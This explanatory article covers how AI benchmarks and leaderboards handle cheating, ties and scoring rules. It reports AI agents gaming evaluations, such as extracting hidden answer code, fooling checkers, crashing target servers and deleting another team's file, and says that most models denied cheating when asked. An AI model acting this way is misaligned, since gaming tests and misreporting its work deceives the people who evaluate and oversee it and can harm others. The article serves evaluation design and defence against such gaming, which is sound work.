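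These rates are much higher than an earlier figure from the US standards agency NIST. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The figures are not directly comparable, because they cover logs from different periods and different models. NIST also warns that its review tool may have missed some cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

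A stated pass mark may encourage agents to cheat. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents learned that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

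| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These cheating rates can't be used to correct a model's score on another benchmark, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. How often a model cheats also depends on the opportunities a test offers and the instructions it gives.

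### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect a headline result. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then runs a model on it six times. It fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds on a task of length h, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b).

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

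The 50% success rate is itself a pass mark, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Suppose Aster has a 50% horizon of 12 hours with b = 1, and Birch has one of 8 hours with b = 2. Aster leads on the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is 3 hours and Birch's is 4.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR (2026) tested it and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World reports METR's three estimates.

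| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Success | More than 270 hours |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, though all three are based on the same runs of the model. METR considered none of them a robust measure of what the model could do. Its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable at the time because it had too few tasks that long. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

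How METR treats cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 30% of runs, cheats in 40% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is then below 16 hours, about 16 hours or above 16 hours, respectively. When there are few longer tasks to show where the model starts to fail, the estimates under the last two rules depend on extrapolating the curve.

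Smaller choices in the analysis have less effect. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Counting cheating as failure is probably the best of the three rules, since it gives no credit for a detected exploit. It may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and cheating that reviewers miss still earns credit. Discarding the runs is worse if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, because it removes failures from the record.

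The same rule would be a weak deterrent if developers used it to reward models in training. A model that can't solve a task gets 0 for an honest failure and 0 for a detected cheat, but 1 for an undetected one, so it loses nothing by cheating. If reviewers catch a share d of cheats and deduct λ points for each, cheating has a negative expected score only when

λ > (1 − d)/d.

A penalty just above 0.25 is enough if reviewers catch 80%, but it has to exceed 4 if they catch only 20%. A penalty that large would also seriously harm a model that they wrongly accused.

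## Which rules and procedures reduce gaming

A penalty for cheating works only if someone detects the cheating, and it doesn't stop a rounding rule or default outcome from raising a score by accident. Election officials face both cheating and accidental errors. They set the rules before anyone votes, recount close results and check machine totals against paper ballots. Each of these practices has some counterpart in AI evaluation.

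### Fixing the rules before the scores arrive

If election law specifies in advance how to settle a tie, nobody can pick the method that suits their candidate. Preregistration applies the same principle to benchmarks by having evaluators write down and approve their method before they test a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, calls this best practice.

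MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, also freezes its code before each submission deadline. The standard schedule in a May 2024 copy of its rules allows only bug fixes from 16 weeks before the deadline and no changes in the last four weeks. For tests of running models, the organizers release the random seeds a week before the deadline, which leaves entrants little time to tune a system to them.

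Freezing the rules also preserves any mistakes in them. MLPerf's submitters can depart from the rules by a two-thirds vote, which helps in an emergency but lets the companies being tested change the terms. Publishing a bad rule early doesn't make it fair, since an alphabetical tie-breaker favours a model named Aster no matter when the organizer announces it.

### Recounts

A leaderboard could re-mark the saved answers of the top two models whenever their scores are within a stated margin. Florida similarly orders a machine recount of an election whenever the margin is half a percentage point or less, so no official has to decide whether a particular result deserves one. Running the models again would be more like holding a new election, because their answers could also change by chance.

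Re-marking requires saved outputs. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs and transcripts from leaderboard entries. According to NIST, these let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole that exposed official fixes in a project's history. Full logs take up storage and can reveal test questions or commercial secrets.

MLPerf requires every organization that submits results to review at least one other submission, and the organizers pair organizations with similar numbers of results. Rivals have a good reason to look for faults, though they may be slow to report a shortcut that they use themselves.

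### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks a reported election winner against a random sample of paper ballots. The organizer first sets a risk limit, such as 5%, which is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong winner. Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017.

In a simple version with two candidates, suppose the machines report that A won 55% of the votes:

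1. Start with a value of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the value by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, if the ballot is for A, and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, if it is for B.
3. Confirm A as the winner if the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20.
4. If it has not reached 20 after a set number of ballots, count every ballot by hand.

If the election was really a tie, the value is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9, so it stays at 1 on average. Because it also can't fall below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If A really lost, the chance is even smaller.

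| Reported share for the winner | Average number of ballots, if the report is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 610 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

On a benchmark, a judge model could replace the machines and a panel of people could do the hand count. If the judge preferred Aster to Birch on 55% of 10,000 prompts, the panel would need to check about 600 prompts to confirm Aster's lead. If the judge preferred Aster on only 51%, the panel might as well check all 10,000. Audits of this kind therefore take little work when the lead is clear and far more when it is close, which is when small rules matter most.

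The International Network asks evaluators to compare a judge model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. This comparison would reveal an unreliable judge, but it does not limit the chance of ranking the wrong model first. A formal audit would also have weaknesses. People disagree about chatbot answers far more than about marked ballots, and the audit would miss a bad scoring rule if the panel applied the same rule by hand.

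### Testing an evaluation with null submissions

Evaluators can check a benchmark's scoring before release by submitting null answers and the reference answers. An empty answer, a fixed sentence and a list of every plausible answer should score no better than chance, and the reference answers should earn full marks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, a flaw that one such test would have exposed before release.

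The developers of Terminal-Bench 3, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, ran such checks while building it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records, which cover 639 scored tasks and $105,933 of spending on agents.

| Type of run | Runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 21,219 | Can an agent solve the task? |
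| Agent told to pass by any available route | 4,668 | Can an agent fool the checker? |
| Author's reference solution | 1,605 | Does the intended solution pass? |
| Empty solution | 1,309 | Does doing nothing fail? |

No ordinary agent honestly passed 125 of the tasks. All 125 would show the same 0% on a leaderboard, but the other evidence divided them into very different groups:

- 78 had a reference solution that passed every time anyone ran it, and no sign of the faults below.
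- 14 rejected their own reference solution.
- 8 failed mostly because of infrastructure faults. In one of these, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any substantial work.
- 4 could be passed only by fooling the checker.
- 21 lacked the evidence to show that a solution was possible.

The 78 tasks are only candidates for hard tasks, because the reference solution had passed at least twice on just 25 of them. Some of the sorting also relied on judge models, and a panel of judges agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

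A task that nobody can pass lowers every score in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the order of the models. It can still keep a model below a fixed pass mark. If the mark is 50%, a model that passes 46 of 100 tasks falls short, even if ten of the tasks are impossible and it passed 51% of the others. The four tasks that can only be passed by cheating are worse, because they can move an agent that cheats above one that doesn't.

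Lue Chee Lip and colleagues did not compare rankings with and without these checks, so their study is good evidence that the checks find faults, but not of how often those faults change which model ranks first. An empty run takes very little effort, so there is little reason to skip it. Adversarial runs take more effort, and a failed attack rules out only that attack.

### The checklist and CVE-Bench

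Zhu and colleagues collected such precautions into a checklist for agent tests. Its three parts cover whether an agent needs the intended ability to complete the task, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and how openly the developers report the test's limits. Its items include clearing old data between tasks, keeping answers out of the agent's reach, and investigating any task that agents pass suspiciously often. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in how success was decided, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

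Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The separate effects of the two main repairs add up to more than that, perhaps because some agents had benefited from both faults. One fault was discovered because agents passed every trial run of a certain attack. They could contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the target website do it, as the task required.

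This is a large improvement, but the evidence comes from one benchmark whose developers also wrote the checklist. They knew the code well, so an outsider using the same list might find fewer problems. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes the repairs from the developers' perspective.

A checklist also needs repeating as agents find new ways to game the test. NIST found that in at least 4.8% of its logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent had succeeded by crashing the target server with a denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the assigned weakness. NIST rewrote the instructions to state that this would count as failure. It also narrowed a ban on looking up "any additional information" about the weakness, so agents may now read the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but still may not look up detailed analyses or attack code.

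### Training every model before the test

Developers may have a reason to train for a benchmark even when its scoring code has no faults. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game. The organizer first chooses an amount of training, Δ, to give every model on the same task data. Each developer then chooses its own extra training, e. A model with ability θ scores v(θ, Δ + e), and its developer's payoff is

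reward for its rank − c(e),

where c(e) is the cost of the extra training. An ordinary leaderboard has Δ = 0. The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose two models, Aster and Birch, score 80 and 79 without extra training. Each extra point costs a developer 1, first place is worth 10 more than second, and Aster wins ties. If neither developer pays for extra training, Birch's developer can take first place for slightly more than 1. Aster's developer then has to train too, and the contest escalates until it has spent 9 and Aster has reached 89. Passing Aster would now cost Birch's developer more than 10, so it gives up. Aster then no longer needs the extra training, but if its developer stops, Birch's developer has a reason to start again, so the contest never settles.

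Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever any model can pass the one directly above it with less effort than the higher rank is worth. If no model can, the only equilibrium is for nobody to do extra training, and the ranking follows ability. Shared training helps because any training after it brings smaller gains. If shared training raised the effort needed to overtake in the example from just over 1 to 12, Birch would have no reason to start extra training.

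The proof assumes that:

- the cost of training never falls and rises at least in proportion to the amount;
- scores rise with ability, while extra training brings diminishing gains up to a limit;
- a weaker model's disadvantage in training cost doesn't shrink at higher scores;
- developers know one another's abilities, and scores contain no luck;
- the tie-breaking rule never favours the weaker model.

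The result also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer chooses one amount of training. It doesn't exclude an equilibrium in which developers choose at random, so the paper's claim that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium should be limited to pure strategies.

To estimate the size of the effect, Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the models' ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, or 24,000 examples, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps. They extrapolated the second figure to more than 100 times the range they measured, and real competing models differ in more than size, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the number.

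The method also requires access to each model's weights or to a training service, and a small leaderboard may have neither for closed models. It takes computing time, and it partly measures how well a model learns from new examples. A developer who plans to use a model as supplied may care more about its score before that training.

### What current policies require

The policies differ most on ties and withdrawals.

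| Policy | Ties | Thresholds | Rule changes | Withdrawn results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf | Tie-breakers for committee votes, none for equal results | 2% for minor faults, 5% for challenges after publication | Code freeze before each round | Allowed until shortly before publication |
| International Network | No rule | Report uncertainty and the method of combining scores | Numbered versions | No rule |
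| NIST on cheating | No rule | Discard rare violations, fail common ones automatically | Public specifications that others can help update | No rule |
| Arena | A different rank for each model, with a rank spread | At least 1,000 votes and a stable rating | Dated changelog | Allowed for private tests, not for public models once testing starts |

MLPerf has the most detailed rules. If its review committee ties on a vote, a chair who has not submitted results decides. If no chair is able and willing to decide, the committee uses a random number generator. When there are more than two options, the committee compares every pair, as in Copeland's rule, and uses the sizes of the defeats if no option beats all the others.

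The two percentage thresholds allow some faults that affect the ranking to go uncorrected. During review, the committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, but only if it doesn't affect the order of competitors. After publication, a challenge requires a fault that changes performance by more than 5%. Suppose a system processes 1,000 items a second and its rival processes 970. If correcting a fault found after publication would cut the first system to 960, it should rank below its rival, but the 4% reduction is too small for a challenge.

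Rules that let entrants withdraw results also allow gaming. In MLPerf's example schedule, entrants receive a summary of everyone's results on submission day and have 19 more days to withdraw their own. A company can therefore hide results that compare badly with its rivals', and because the review is confidential, the public can't tell how many were withdrawn. MLPerf is stricter about systems that are not yet on sale, and marks their results invalid if the finished product doesn't later match them, allowing for noise.

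MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a result without submitting it for review to disclose that it is unverified.

The US government's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. It came from CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's earlier advice on cheating is to have several AI reviewers read transcripts, give them the intended solutions, and check their findings by hand. It gives no threshold for how many violations make cheating "common", so an evaluator should set one before seeing which option helps a particular model.

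The International Network's guidance also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 200-question test, that leaves only 40 to 60 questions for the score, which makes ties more likely. The guidance notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

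### Published rules or partly secret ones

Publishing everything lets outsiders find faults. A user spotted the DROP problem from public outputs. NIST had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned this only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. Zhao and colleagues list unclear documentation among the frequent complaints about the Open LLM Leaderboard.

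Secrecy helps when it prevents a model from preparing for the exact test. NIST suggests extra checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as running its program on different numbers to catch hard-coded answers. In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing programme, AITE, that evaluates models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. However, outsiders can't check secret questions, and an organizer could quietly change them.

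Hiding test questions can make a score more accurate, but hiding a deadline or a tie-breaking rule only favours people who happen to know it. MLPerf, for example, accepts entries up to an hour late but states that it will advertise this "as little as possible". An organizer can publish all the rules and keep the questions secret. Before the contest, it can also publish a hash of the question file, which is a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. It can then release the file once the questions are retired.

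### Random or repeatable tie-breaking

Random tie-breaking gives no permanent advantage to models whose names come early in the alphabet or that were submitted early. Critics object that two people who run the same evaluation could get different rankings, and that an organizer could redraw until a favourite wins.

Chen and colleagues also object that if a lottery settles ties, a weaker developer may train just enough to tie and get a chance at the prize. A fixed rule that favours the stronger model removes this incentive, but organizers need the benchmark to find out which model is stronger. Chen and colleagues regard the problem as mainly technical because exact ties are rare when scores are highly precise, but ties are common on a test with 30 or 500 questions.

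In Colorado's election audits, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a seed, and a published program uses it to choose the ballots. This makes the choice unpredictable beforehand while letting anyone repeat it afterwards. A leaderboard could break ties the same way, provided that it draws among developers rather than models. Otherwise, a company with three tied copies of a model would get three chances. When ties occur inside a measure such as Hits@K, the expected score over all orderings of the tied items is better because it needs no draw.

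### Ranks or bands

Some researchers would replace ranks instead of repairing them. One option is a band, which groups models that the data can't reliably separate, so that a one-question lead isn't reported as a higher rank. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, propose letting users choose the kinds of prompt that matter to them and get a ranking weighted to match.

An analysis of 135,634 Arena votes supports doubts about using a single ranking. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those, although the answers often barely differed. But the evidence that custom rankings help people choose is limited to interviews and trials with ten participants. Custom weights would also let a developer advertise whichever weighting puts its model first.

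Bands also have a logical problem. Suppose three models score 80, 78 and 76, and only a gap of at least 3 points is convincing. The model at 78 can't be separated from either of the others, but the model at 80 is clearly better than the one at 76. Any set of bands must either split a pair that looks equal or group the best model with the worst. The edge of a band is also a threshold, and in Chen and colleagues' game, rewards for reaching a top group concentrate competition just below its edge.

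Scores, with a table showing which pairs of models differ convincingly, are probably more useful for choosing a model than ranks or bands. A contest with one prize still has to rank its entrants, so it needs a fair rule for breaking ties.

### Rules for a small leaderboard

A hypothetical leaderboard has 400 hidden short-answer questions and runs a new round every three months. Each model answers every question five times. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so scores run from −2,000 to 2,000. The organizer publishes these rules.

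| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Missing answers | Refusals and empty, cut-off or unreadable answers score 0, the same as "I don't know". If the organizer's server fails, the model answers again. |
| Rounding | Whole-number scores decide the ranks. The organizer rounds only the percentages printed beside them. |
| Ties | Models with equal scores share a rank, and the table skips the next one. If there is a single prize, a public dice roll chooses among the tied developers. |
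| Close results | If the top two are within 20 points, two people who can't see the models' names re-mark all their answers. |
| Copies | Before the round, each company, together with its subsidiaries, names one model for ranking. Its other models appear in an unranked list. |
| Withdrawals | Developers can withdraw until the entry deadline, before any scores exist. After that, every score stays public, with a note if the developer has withdrawn the model. |
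| Rule changes | The organizer numbers each version and freezes it four weeks before a round. If a fault appears later, it re-marks every entry and publishes the old and new tables together. |

Before each new version, the organizer enters an empty model, a fixed sentence, a list of likely answers and the reference answers. The empty model should score exactly 0, the fixed sentence and the list of likely answers should score below 0, and the reference answers should score 2,000.

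In the first round, Birch's developer enters two versions and names Birch 1 for ranking.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Missing | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 1,500 | 400 | 100 | 1,100 | joint 1st |
| Birch 1 | 1,480 | 380 | 140 | 1,100 | joint 1st |
| Cedar | 1,520 | 480 | 0 | 1,040 | 3rd |
| Birch 2 | 1,510 | 395 | 95 | 1,115 | unranked |

Birch 2 has the highest score, but its developer can't switch to it after seeing the results. If the leaderboard had counted only right answers, Cedar would have come first because it guessed whenever it was unsure. If the leaderboard had dropped missing answers, Birch 1 would have beaten Aster by 79.6% to 78.9%.

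The tie for first place triggers a re-mark of 4,000 answers. At ten seconds per answer, each marker needs about 11 hours, which is feasible four times a year.

Some weaknesses remain. Losing a point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold at 50%, which won't suit every user. The rule on copies depends on companies being honest about who owns what. The test is also small. If a model gave the same answer on all five attempts, its score could easily be 160 points higher or lower on another 400 questions, so Cedar's 60-point deficit may be luck. The organizer would need to write more questions to fix this, because further attempts at the same ones would not help.
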